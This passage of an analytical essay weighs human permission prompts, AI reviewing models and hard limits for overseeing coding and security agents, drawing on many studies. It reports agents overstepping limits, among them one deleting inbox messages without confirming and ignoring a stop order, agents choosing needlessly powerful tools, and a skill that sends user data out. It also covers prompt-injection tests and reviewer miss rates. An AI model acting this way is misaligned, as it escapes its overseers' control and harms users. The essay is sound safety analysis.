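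In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The user might have approved something similar earlier, or asked for a tidy-up without meaning a permanent deletion. Users have an advantage here because they know what they meant. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and concluded that repeated clicks on "allow" may reflect habit, fatigue or time pressure. A reviewing model that treats those clicks as consent could repeat the user's careless approvals much faster than the user could.

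Independent tests have found higher miss rates on deliberately difficult tasks. In the spring, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent in auto mode on 128 vague requests, such as cancelling a stale job when similar jobs nearby belonged to other people. The agent attempted 142 unsafe actions, and 115 (81%) went through. Some were of kinds that the product allows without a check. The reviewing model checked 91 of the unsafe actions and missed 64 (70%). It also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it checked (32%).

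Ji and colleagues designed the tasks so that permitted and forbidden targets looked alike, and they say their rates are not comparable with the 17%. They also tested an earlier version than the one in the August experiment. But vague requests are common in ordinary work, and a reviewer that does well on obvious dangers may do badly on these. No human approvers took the same test, though a person who had made the request would at least know which jobs were theirs if they read the prompt.

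Another difficulty is that an action's description may not reveal its effect. A command to build a program can delete files if someone has written the build instructions that way. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 682 tasks with various dangers and on 102 where the harm was hidden inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. They used another company's model as the reviewer, so the results do not directly measure Anthropic's product. In the first set, harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% when the agent ran without any approval. In the hidden-harm set, it occurred in 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% without approval.

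Wu, Chen and colleagues then tried their own system, which runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and shows the reviewing model what changed. If the model rejects the changes, the system discards them. When the researchers replaced Claude Code's built-in check with this system, keeping the same agent and reviewing model, the rate of harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-danger tasks and from 14.8% to 10.0% on the others. The system can't undo effects outside the sealed copy, such as a message sent to another company's server, so the researchers cut off network access.

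These results count against reviewing models that see only the proposed command, but they don't support returning to human approval, because a person who sees only the command has the same problem and less patience. The results suggest that the evidence a reviewer receives can matter as much as whether the reviewer is a person or a model. When the experiment left out the record of effects, the reviewing model blocked 62% of harmless commands that looked identical to dangerous ones, compared with 1% when the record was included.

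Deliberate attacks are harder to assess, because attackers adapt. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. In response, Anthropic strengthened the reviewing model, whose miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the retest used attacks Anthropic had never seen, so the model is less likely to have merely learned the examples.

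Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, another company, to test prompt injection against three of Anthropic's models in auto mode. None of the 720 attempts succeeded. The attempts consisted of 72 scenarios run ten times each, and if only the scenarios count as independent, the result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4%. More importantly, the test could show very little about what the reviewing model contributed, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the reviewing model or other added safeguards.

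Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes an outside researcher's report, later in August, of getting past auto mode in most of a few attempts. Willison, a software developer who writes about agent security, accepts that a reviewing model is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he points to the 11% of dangerous commands it missed and wants more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

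### Leaving the exceptions to people

Supporters of reviewing models expect people to make better decisions once the routine requests are gone. If 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, a model that catches 89% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones would block about 9 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. These rates come from different tests, so the result is only illustrative. A person reviewing the blocked actions would have 49 cases to read instead of 10,000, few enough for most people to give them some thought. Nearly one in five of those cases would be dangerous, compared with one in a thousand of the original actions.

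With the same numbers, a random audit would probably miss a dangerous action that the model had allowed. There would be about one among more than 9,900 allowed actions, and an auditor who read 500 of them at random would have roughly a 5% chance of finding it. Audits would need to focus on actions that could do serious damage, or start from signs that something had gone wrong.

Older evidence suggests that giving a person the final say can make a good system worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses appeared mainly in decision tasks. Combinations tended to do better than either partner alone when people were stronger than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. The experiments predate today's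 agents, and an average over so many tasks can't settle how a particular security team should work. But approving commands is a decision task, and the AI was far stronger in Anthropic's experiment, so a human veto over the model's blocks would probably do harm.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group reviewed all 18 actions. In another group, a reviewing model allowed eight routine actions and sent the other ten to the participant.

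The reviewing model sent ten actions to participants, including all seven unrequested ones. Participants blocked only 53.9% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% in the group that approved everything by hand. The groups were small and this gap may be due to chance, but having fewer prompts produced no obvious improvement. A session of a few minutes may be too short for approval fatigue to set in, so there may have been little for fewer prompts to relieve. Not every approval was necessarily a mistake, since some participants may have wanted the lounge pass.

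People in both groups blocked unrequested actions about four times as often as Anthropic's testers blocked dangerous commands. The studies differ too much to compare directly, but Yan described each action in plain language, and more than a third were ones a participant might want to refuse. This suggests that the 13.6% figure depends on what people are asked to judge and is not a fixed limit on human ability.

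When auto mode blocks an action, it sends the action back to the agent, which usually looks for another route without asking anyone. This reduces its reliance on people's answers and avoids the problem of users who approve whatever reaches them. But it depends on the agent respecting the reason for the block. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another approach, and the practitioner could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit. An agent that can't open a database's firewall to everyone might reasonably look for a narrower rule, but it might also look for another way to expose the database.

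Setting the rules in advance is also difficult. A third group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to the permission prompt, and they blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions. Of the unrequested actions that went ahead, 90% did so because a participant had approved them when asked. Security staff who write rules professionally would probably choose "allow" or "never" more often. But an "ask" rule still leaves the decision to the person using the tool, and doubts about how well that person decides were the original reason for proposing a reviewing model.

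## The case for limiting what agents can do

An engineer may click "allow" without reading, and a reviewing model may misclassify a dangerous command as safe. Supporters of limits assume that a person or model will eventually approve the wrong action, so they try to make sure that the action fails or does little damage. The Five Eyes agencies lean this way, putting containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. Some researchers on law and accountability add that an organisation shouldn't be able to justify a dangerous system by appointing a person to watch it.

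### Making mistakes cheaper

Reviewers reduce the number of dangerous actions that go ahead, while limits mainly reduce the damage each one does:

expected harm = dangerous actions attempted × share that go ahead × cost of each

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose an agent attempts 10 dangerous actions. Each would cost 100 without limits and 10 with them.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Expected harm |
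|---|---|---|
| No reviewer, no limits | 10 × 1 × 100 | 1,000 |
| Reviewer who catches half | 10 × 0.5 × 100 | 500 |
| Limits, no reviewer | 10 × 1 × 10 | 100 |
| Limits and the same reviewer | 10 × 0.5 × 10 | 50 |

Limits do better than the reviewer here because they remove 90% of the harm, while the reviewer stops only half of the actions. A reviewer that caught 89% of them, as Anthropic's model did with clearly dangerous commands, would reduce the harm to 110, nearly as low as the limits do. Limits also seldom reduce the harm from every action equally. If one of the ten actions publishes customer records and still causes harm of 100, the total under limits alone rises from 100 to 190.

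### Limits on the firewall repair

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. To repair the retailer's payment service, the agent has to read that service's logs and add the new version's addresses to a firewall rule. Its credential, the digital key that determines what it may do, could allow only those two actions. If the agent then proposed opening the firewall to every address and the engineer clicked "allow", the firewall software would still reject the change.

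That check has to happen outside the model. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming, and did not stop when she told it to.

Ordinary credentials often give an agent much more access than its task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent asked to summarise the open issues in one project on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The agent needs two read-only tools, but one common type of access token gives it about 40, including 16 that can change things, in every project the user can reach. In one reported case, instructions hidden in a public project led an agent to read its user's private projects and publish them. A token that only allowed reading that public project would have prevented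 this.

Credentials can also be set to expire. In the system that Parkinson and colleagues propose, an agent gets extra permissions for a limited time, in their example up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. If an attacker took control of the retailer's agent at midnight, the firewall permission it had used at nine would have expired. Expiry doesn't prevent a mistake during the repair, since opening a firewall takes a second. The proposal is untested with real agents, and if a permission is withdrawn early, the change takes time to reach every service.

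Isolation limits how far a mistake can spread. If the customer records, the payroll service and the partner's reporting tool each had its own firewall rule, a bad change to the payment rule would expose only the payment service. Parkinson and colleagues would isolate information too. Once an agent has read both untrusted text and private data, their system would stop it from sending anything outside for the rest of the session. The ban would continue even after the agent's permission to read expired, because the agent might still have the data in memory.

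In a staged rollout, the retailer would apply the new rule to one server and check the result before continuing to the others. This works well for faults that quickly cause errors. But an open firewall causes no errors, and payments would start working again, so a routine check would pass. To catch the problem, the retailer would need to try connecting from outside the network. An agent can also rehearse a change on a copy of the network, as the security agent in *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) does to avoid cutting off the only DNS server. A rehearsal can only reveal damage to systems included in the copy, which might leave out the partner's reporting tool.

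Finally, the retailer can make the change reversible by saving the old rule and restoring it after ten minutes unless a second person confirms the new one. That way, the firewall doesn't stay open just because nobody was paying attention.

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes a cloud repair agent that uses reversibility to decide when to involve a person. It first estimates each action's blast radius, meaning how much of the system the action could affect, and then calculates:

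rollback confidence = 1 − (blast radius ÷ largest blast radius among the options) × (1 − ease of reversal)

The agent acts alone if the score is at least 0.6 and otherwise sends the action to a person. Restarting a service has an ease of reversal of 0.10. A restart with the largest blast radius therefore scores 0.10 and goes to a person, while one with a quarter of that blast radius scores 0.775 and goes ahead. Restoring an earlier configuration has an ease of reversal of 0.90, so it always scores at least 0.90 and never goes to a person at this threshold. That seems too lenient, given that the AWS outage of October 2025 began when an old plan overwrote a newer one. The researchers based these values on only 30 past recoveries.

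### How much power agents have now

Many agents already have more access than their tasks require. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 68,312 "skills", packages of instructions and code that people install to give agents new abilities, and found that 6,590 of them, nearly 10%, did things that the user's task did not require or permit. One skill for charting a user's hours of concentrated work also included instructions to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect the user's command history for sending. When the researchers restricted such actions in a test, the actions fell by 89% and the agents still completed every legitimate task.

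Agents often use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, analysed 2,562 MCP applications and warned that a plug-in can inherit broad system privileges with little isolation.

Access to the tools is also often poorly controlled. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 380 of 414 internet-facing MCP servers (92%) lacked OAuth, a standard method of granting limited access to an account. In a larger group of 640 servers, the researchers counted 687 tools that offered to run system commands without requiring a credential. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found wider use of OAuth, on 30% of 7,973 live servers. Another 29% relied on fixed tokens or keys, which typically work until someone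 replaces them.

Agents don't reliably choose the least powerful tool that can do a job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on simulated tasks, 544 in all, each with three narrow tools and three more powerful ones. Every tool could complete the task, but the narrow ones sometimes returned temporary errors. Six of the models used a more powerful tool unnecessarily in over 30% of tasks.

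Errors made agents more likely to choose a more powerful tool than they needed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose one at first in only 5 tasks, but did so in another 13 after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. Infrastructure tasks, the category closest to the firewall repair, had some of the highest rates of such choices. An agent whose narrow firewall change failed because of a lost connection might therefore try a broader one that it didn't need. The best model tested, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, rarely did this, and newer models may be better still, but a firewall that rejects the broader change blocks it even if the model tries it.

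### What narrow permissions cost

An obvious objection to limits is that useful agents need broad access. An agent that summarises GitHub issues today may have to repair a failed build tomorrow, which requires permission to change code. Granting every permission the agent might need would hardly limit it, but an organisation that grants too few will get constant requests for more.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured this trade-off in a fictional company with six departments. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9% of the access it would otherwise have had, counting riskier permissions more heavily. Noyan then added a small model that predicted which permissions each task needed. The reduction rose to 84.4%, but 21% of the test tasks lost at least one permission they required, about twice the maximum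 Noyan had set in advance for practical use.

In a real company, those tasks would fail or send someone a permission prompt. The 84.4% also includes permissions that the model removed by mistake. The model can also be wrong, or an attacker can mislead it with a false description of the task, so this way of setting limits brings back some of the weaknesses of a reviewing model.

Limits also need maintenance. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes tools that gain permissions with each new feature and keep them after developers retire it. At the retailer, someone might put a new service behind the payment firewall rule a year after the security team isolated it. Parkinson and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's permissions with its recent use, then proposing additions and removals to the owner. They caution that additions that each seem reasonable can add up to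 far too much access.

### Harm that no one can reverse

According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a change can be undone exactly only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the person undoing it has the authority to do so without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The retailer can easily meet the first two conditions for a firewall rule, but the third is no longer met once a stranger copies a customer record.

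Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools by how recoverable their effects were and put 115 (21.5%) in the least recoverable class. These ratings are drafts and may be too optimistic, since 67 of the 148 that one of the researchers reviewed with an AI system's help moved to a less recoverable class, while 75 stayed the same.

Restoring an earlier state can also destroy later work. In one set of tests, when a file was legitimately edited after the agent changed it, restoring the saved copy erased the later edit too. An administrator who restores last week's firewall settings could similarly cut off a supplier whom a colleague connected yesterday.

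Many systems can't undo even actions that are reversible in principle. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes rollback as the rarest capability and says it is even rarer for outside effects such as payments. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a snapshot before any destructive action and recommends human approval for irreversible actions that affect other organisations' systems.

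This brings back permission prompts, possibly many of them. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent sessions under a rule that required approval for actions that would be hard to reverse. Once an agent had read data, the rule treated any action that could send data out, including opening a web page, as irreversible unless the destination was on an approved list. It would have required approval for the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace, compared with 18 under a simpler rule that required approval for every change. But it would also have produced 1,904 requests in 1,209 harmless sessions, slightly more than the simpler rule's 1,895. The replay doesn't show how many of the 29 attacks a person would have refused.

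### Who sets the limits and who takes the blame

People still have to set the limits, and they may do it badly. Yan's participants mostly chose "ask", which put off the decision. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports a user study in which people continued to grant more access than necessary. A security team is better placed than someone answering a prompt, because it can spend an afternoon on the decision and have a colleague check it. But a wrong limit affects every action until somebody notices, rather than just one as a wrong click does.

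Relying on the person at the prompt also affects who takes the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the reputation of the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct gauge of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. News reports blamed human error, although managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that blaming them drew attention away from the people who had designed the control room and run the plant.

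The person nearest to an accident doesn't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, and press reports blamed the computer. Elish points out that investigators had spent months on the causes before the accidents became public. Her cases illustrate a pattern but don't establish how common it is. Still, the retailer might well discipline the engineer who clicked "allow" and leave payroll behind the same firewall rule.

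Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that rules requiring human oversight can encourage the use of flawed algorithms. He reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents about algorithms in government. Most of the research he found suggests that people can't reliably correct an algorithm's mistakes. If so, oversight rules make flawed systems look safe enough to adopt, and they move responsibility from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who operate it. For example, after a false facial-recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, even though the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

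Green would require agencies to justify human oversight before they use an algorithm, and would presume that the oversight doesn't work until they show that it does. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show that the algorithm is trustworthy. It would also need experimental evidence that people can oversee the algorithm, preferably from tests with ordinary volunteers first and then with the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan.

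A retailer that followed the same principle would plant harmless imitations of dangerous changes among its engineers' prompts and count how many the engineers caught. If they caught 14%, as Anthropic's testers did, the retailer could not treat the prompts as a safeguard and would have to restrict the agent or do without it.

Green's evidence comes largely from algorithms that advise judges, police and social workers, often by predicting what someone will do. An engineer can see at the time that a firewall rule admitting every address is a mistake, so people may be better at catching errors like that than wrong predictions. Green also cites a study of child-welfare staff who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. A private company has no elected body to approve its plans, so a regulator or an outside auditor would have to take that role.

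His demand for evidence still seems right, and it should apply equally to reviewing models and to limits, which can also create a false sense of security. Simple limits are at least easy to test. Before the agent starts work, someone can use its credential to try to open the shared firewall rule and see whether the attempt fails.

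## Whether reviewers notice rare dangerous actions

An engineer at a permission prompt is only useful if they recognise dangerous requests. People who doubt that engineers can do this often blame "complacency". They use the word for three separate effects: complacency itself (checking less), automation bias (deferring to a displayed verdict), and the low-prevalence effect (missing rare things more often than common ones, even without automation). Prevalence is the share of items that contain a target.

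Suppose the engineer approves the rule that opens the retailer's firewall to every address. If the cause was complacency, the engineer might well have caught the mistake if they had no other work to do. If it was automation bias, removing the agent's note that the change was "internal only" would have helped. If it was the rarity of dangerous requests, neither change would have done much, and a safer agent would make the engineer a worse reviewer because dangerous requests would become even rarer.

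### Steady automation and divided attention

In the classic experiment on complacency, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The share of malfunctions it detected stayed low or stayed high for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

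After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. But when watching the automation was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied.

Parasuraman and colleagues found that people checked automation less well when its reliability was steady than when it changed, even though some of the steady automation was poor. This happened only when people were also busy with something else. The finding is narrower than the popular version, that people stop checking good automation. Both conditions fit the retailer's engineer, who is trying to get payments working when an agent that has made forty sound repairs asks for permission. They are a worse fit for an analyst who only reads alerts.

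*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review, concludes that complacency affects both experts and novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

Participants in the simulator had to notice a failure that the routine had not detected, whereas a permission prompt interrupts the engineer and waits for an answer. This helps because the engineer knows there is something to check, but the engineer may still not check it.

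### Rare targets without any automation

In a typical visual search experiment, people look through hundreds of pictures and report whether each contains a target. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, found that performance became "disturbingly inaccurate" when targets were rare. Their participants looked for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent photographs of other objects, rather like an X-ray of a suitcase. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of the targets when at most one picture in ten contains one.

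A danger that appears one time in ten is still common compared with most dangers in computing. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used millions of trials to study much rarer targets. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, a group of 30 kinds. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognise, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

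The result matters for permission prompts because dangerous commands come in many kinds. Even if one command in a hundred were harmful, a firewall rule that admits every address might appear only once in ten thousand commands. An engineer who reliably spots a command that deletes a database may have had almost no practice spotting that rule.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes the misses to haste: people who seldom find anything start answering more quickly, and sometimes realise a moment too late that they had seen the target. When people could correct their last answer, they caught many of these mistakes. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of displays, and attributed most misses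 to drifting attention. Both explanations could be partly right. A few seconds to take back a click would help an engineer who had answered too fast, provided the command had not yet run, but would not help one whose attention had drifted.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts pictures that stay on the screen until the person responds with older vigilance experiments, in which people watch for signals that appear only briefly. A permission prompt is like the pictures because it also waits for a response. An engineer on the loop who watches tool calls scroll past is doing something closer to a vigilance task.

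Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber Vigilance*, ran such a task with 24 volunteers from an American air force base and the surrounding area. For 40 minutes, volunteers watched columns of internet addresses and port numbers, and pressed a key whenever the newest entry matched one further down. They had three seconds to respond. New entries arrived 8 or 16 times a minute, and either 5% or 20% of the updates contained a match. The volunteers detected these shares of the matches:

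| Pace | 5% of updates contain a match | 20% of updates contain a match |
|---|---|---|
| 8 updates a minute | 88.5% | 89.1% |
| 16 updates a minute | 55.7% | 77.2% |

Rarity made almost no difference to detection rates at the slow pace, but lowered them by more than 20 percentage points at the fast pace. Each condition had only six people, and the pattern narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06), so the evidence is only suggestive. If the pattern is real, rare dangers are hard to notice mainly when the reviewer is short of time. Detection also fell to 69% in the last ten minutes, from about 80% in each earlier period.

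The volunteers' only task was matching addresses, just as monitoring was the only task in Parasuraman and colleagues' second arrangement, but here people missed many matches. Undivided attention evidently isn't enough when the work comes too fast. However, the volunteers weren't security analysts, and Sawyer and colleagues acknowledge that software could have found these matches. They also expect real attacks to be much rarer than 5% of events, which would presumably make the fast condition even harder.

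### Rare malicious emails

There is less direct evidence on rare attacks in email. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave participants 300 messages to deal with in a simulated clerical job, and made 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell logarithmically as attacks became rarer, so each halving of the attack rate lowered it by roughly the same amount.

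The participants were 33 students, according to *Phishing psychology* (2019), a blog post by the security company Kaspersky. Each student in the 1% group saw only three attacks. If the groups were about equal in size, the result for rare attacks is based on roughly 33 attacks in total.

Wei (2023) tried to reproduce the finding in a master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, using real emails and a larger set of messages. Phishing made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of what participants saw, and Wei found no significant difference in miss rates between the groups. Too small a sample can hide a real effect, so this null result doesn't refute the earlier finding. Wei's participants also only had to pick out phishing emails, while Sawyer and Hancock's had clerical work to do as well. That difference may matter, because complacency in the flight simulator emerged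 when participants had to divide their attention.

Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox" in teams of people and machines. Automation makes attacks rarer, so people become more likely to miss the ones that remain. In a hypothetical company, 100 of 10,000 emails are attacks and people catch 80% of them, so 20 get through. The company installs a filter that removes 90 of the attacks. If people still caught 80% of the remaining ten, two would get through, but if rarity cut their catch rate to 40%, six would.

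Six is three times as many as the company expected but far fewer than 20, so the paradox doesn't justify going without a filter. It does mean that multiplying the filter's miss rate by the miss rate reviewers had before the filter was added can underestimate how many dangerous actions get through.

Whether reviewers notice dangerous actions also depends heavily on which actions they see. Evidence from visual search suggests that they would find dangerous ones more easily in a queue that holds only the actions a reviewing model has blocked.

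### Microsoft's trial with phishing analysts

Microsoft sells an AI agent that divides a queue this way. Employees report suspicious emails, the agent closes those it judges harmless, and analysts read the rest. Bono, who works for Microsoft, tested the agent in a randomised trial with 167 security analysts from outside the company (*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, 2025).

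Each analyst judged 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported. A control group of 52 saw them in random order and heard nothing about AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a short explanation. The emails that the agent had called malicious came first. The remaining 59 saw the emails in the same order but without verdicts, and did not know that an agent had sorted them.

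The agent had judged all 93 emails in the trial's collection correctly, so Bono added mistakes for analysts to catch. In every queue, one malicious email carried a false "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email carried a false "malicious" verdict, with explanations that contained no obvious contradictions. Bono also told the analysts who saw verdicts that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and about 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

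The trial's best-known results are that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute and that the accuracy of verdicts rose by 77%. Accuracy was measured by F1, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are real, and rose from 0.53 to 0.93. Bono calculated both results as if the agent had closed the emails it judged harmless, although the analysts in the trial read all 25. Bono also assumed in both calculations that the agent makes no mistakes.

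Microsoft's internal tests suggest that the agent finds about 80% of attacks and that about 80% of its alarms are real. With an agent of that quality, the gain in accuracy falls to 48%. If 20% of the reported emails are malicious, instead of the 12% in Bono's sample, the gain in speed falls to 3.1 times. Both are still large improvements. In the main calculation, 83% of the gain in speed came from analysts not having to read emails the agent had closed.

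The results do not fully support Bono's conclusion that the gains came with no loss of protection. With the less accurate agent, the combination found 70% of attacks, compared with 79% for the control group. After adjustment for the analysts' experience, the estimated loss was 4 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance, but a trial of this size could also miss a real loss.

How analysts treated the agent's mistakes is more informative about oversight. This table gives the share of analysts' answers that were wrong for each kind of email:

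| Email | Agent's verdict | Wrong, with verdict shown | Wrong, control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious | Not malicious | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious | 54% | 48% |

Bono finds no sign that analysts rubber-stamped malicious verdicts. Analysts who saw a false "malicious" verdict accepted it 54% of the time, but 48% of the control group called the same emails malicious without prompting. Analysts with the agent also spent about 50% longer on malicious emails, roughly 2.8 minutes compared with 1.9 (the paper labels these figures as seconds, but the totals only add up in minutes). They seem to have treated an alarm as a reason to investigate. But each analyst saw only one false alarm, so the true rate of accepting false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from 13 points below the control group's rate to 25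 points above it.

Wrong "not malicious" verdicts had a much clearer effect. About 26 of the 56 analysts who saw one missed the attack, compared with about 9 of 52 in the control group. If an organisation relies on a person to catch what its agent missed, showing them the agent's verdict first would therefore remove much of the benefit of their review.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for tasks like this, separates two reasons for a miss. A reviewer may be unable to tell attacks from harmless emails, or may tell them apart reasonably well but demand strong evidence before raising the alarm. The usual measure of the ability to tell them apart is:

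d′ = z(share of attacks caught) − z(share of harmless emails flagged)

When the agent called an email harmless, seeing that verdict hardly changed how well analysts distinguished attacks from other emails. It mostly made them less willing to call anything an attack, which cut their false-alarm rate from 35% to 14% and the share of attacks they caught from 83% to 54%. Their ability to tell the emails apart can be measured as z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. The published averages give z(0.54) − z(0.14), or about 1.2, for analysts who saw the verdict, and z(0.83) − z(0.35), or about 1.3, for the control group. The calculation is rough because it uses group averages, but the result looks more like automation bias than plain inattention, which should have lowered the analysts' score.

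That reluctance was partly reasonable. Analysts earned four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless email, so they could expect more points from raising the alarm only if they put the chance of an attack above 20%. Anyone who believed Bono's figure for "not malicious" verdicts started with an estimate of 5%. A missed attack can cost a company far more than four false alarms, so the company would want its analysts to raise the alarm on weaker evidence than this scoring rewarded.

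The order of the emails may also explain some of the difference. Analysts who saw verdicts always reached the mislabelled attack after the emails that the agent had flagged, while the control group could reach it at any point in the queue. A comparison with the group that had the sorted queue without verdicts could separate the effect of the order from the effect of the verdicts, but Bono's comparison for these emails includes only the control group.

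Bono takes the misses as support for closing these emails automatically, since analysts mostly agree with the agent anyway. With the trial's figures, 1,000 reported emails would contain about 119 attacks, and an agent that finds 80% of attacks would wrongly close about 24. Analysts who read the closed emails with the verdict attached would spend about 26 hours and catch about 13 of those attacks. They would catch about 20 at the control group's rate, and automatic closure would catch none. Two hours per attack may be too long to spend on routine spam with a bad link, but well worth spending on an email that would have given an intruder the finance director's password. The estimate of 13 may be too high, because attacks would make up under 3% of the closed emails, compared with 5% in the trial.

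### Checking code and checking actions

Bono's analysts had a folder of evidence for every email, but a developer who approves an agent's action often has only the command and a sentence about it. This may help explain why most of the careful code reviewers in Wu and colleagues' developer survey still often approved some actions without close review.

A developer could review code carefully and still approve a dangerous action, because the two tasks differ. In code review, the developer can compare the finished code with the old version, test it, and return to it the next morning. Approving an action means predicting its effect before it happens, usually in the middle of other work. The effect may also leave no trace in the code. For example, an agent could copy a secret key to an outside server while fixing a bug, and the bug fix could still look perfect.

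Some answers suggest that developers take risk into account. Only 21% often let an agent read secret or sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% who often let one use the internet or connected tools that way. But developers who gave their agents more independence also tended to check approvals less, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they made up for this with other safeguards. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

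Asked why they interrupt an agent, 65% of developers said that it had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, while 34% said that it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Risky commands may be less common than misunderstandings, but a developer who watches mainly for misunderstandings could overlook an agent that is doing the assigned task in a dangerous way, as in the firewall repair.

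Wu and colleagues also asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, and 175 gave usable answers. Of these, 66% wanted agents to do the work more reliably. Another concern, raised by 35%, was being able to see what an agent was doing and why, for example in a log they could review. Firm bounds on what an agent could do mattered to 34%, and 19% wanted to be able to limit or undo the damage from its mistakes. In all, 59% mentioned at least one of the last three.

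These answers give some support to the case for limits, but they don't show that developers reject permission prompts, because the category for bounds included approval checkpoints as well as fixed permissions. One developer wanted to decide exactly what an agent could access, modify, delete or deploy "without having to supervise every action".

The survey measures how developers describe their checking, not how often they miss dangers. Respondents decided for themselves what "often" and "close review" meant, and answered from memory about the past month. Wu and colleagues did not ask about lists of pre-approved commands. Respondents who reported careful review may also have overstated how carefully they review code, since half of all respondents agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

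The sample also has problems. Wu and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media, referrals and Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and 64% of respondents lived in the United States. They received 583 submissions and kept 203. Most of the rejected submissions came from people, or possibly bots, who finished suspiciously fast. The filter may have removed some honest answers and kept some written by AI.

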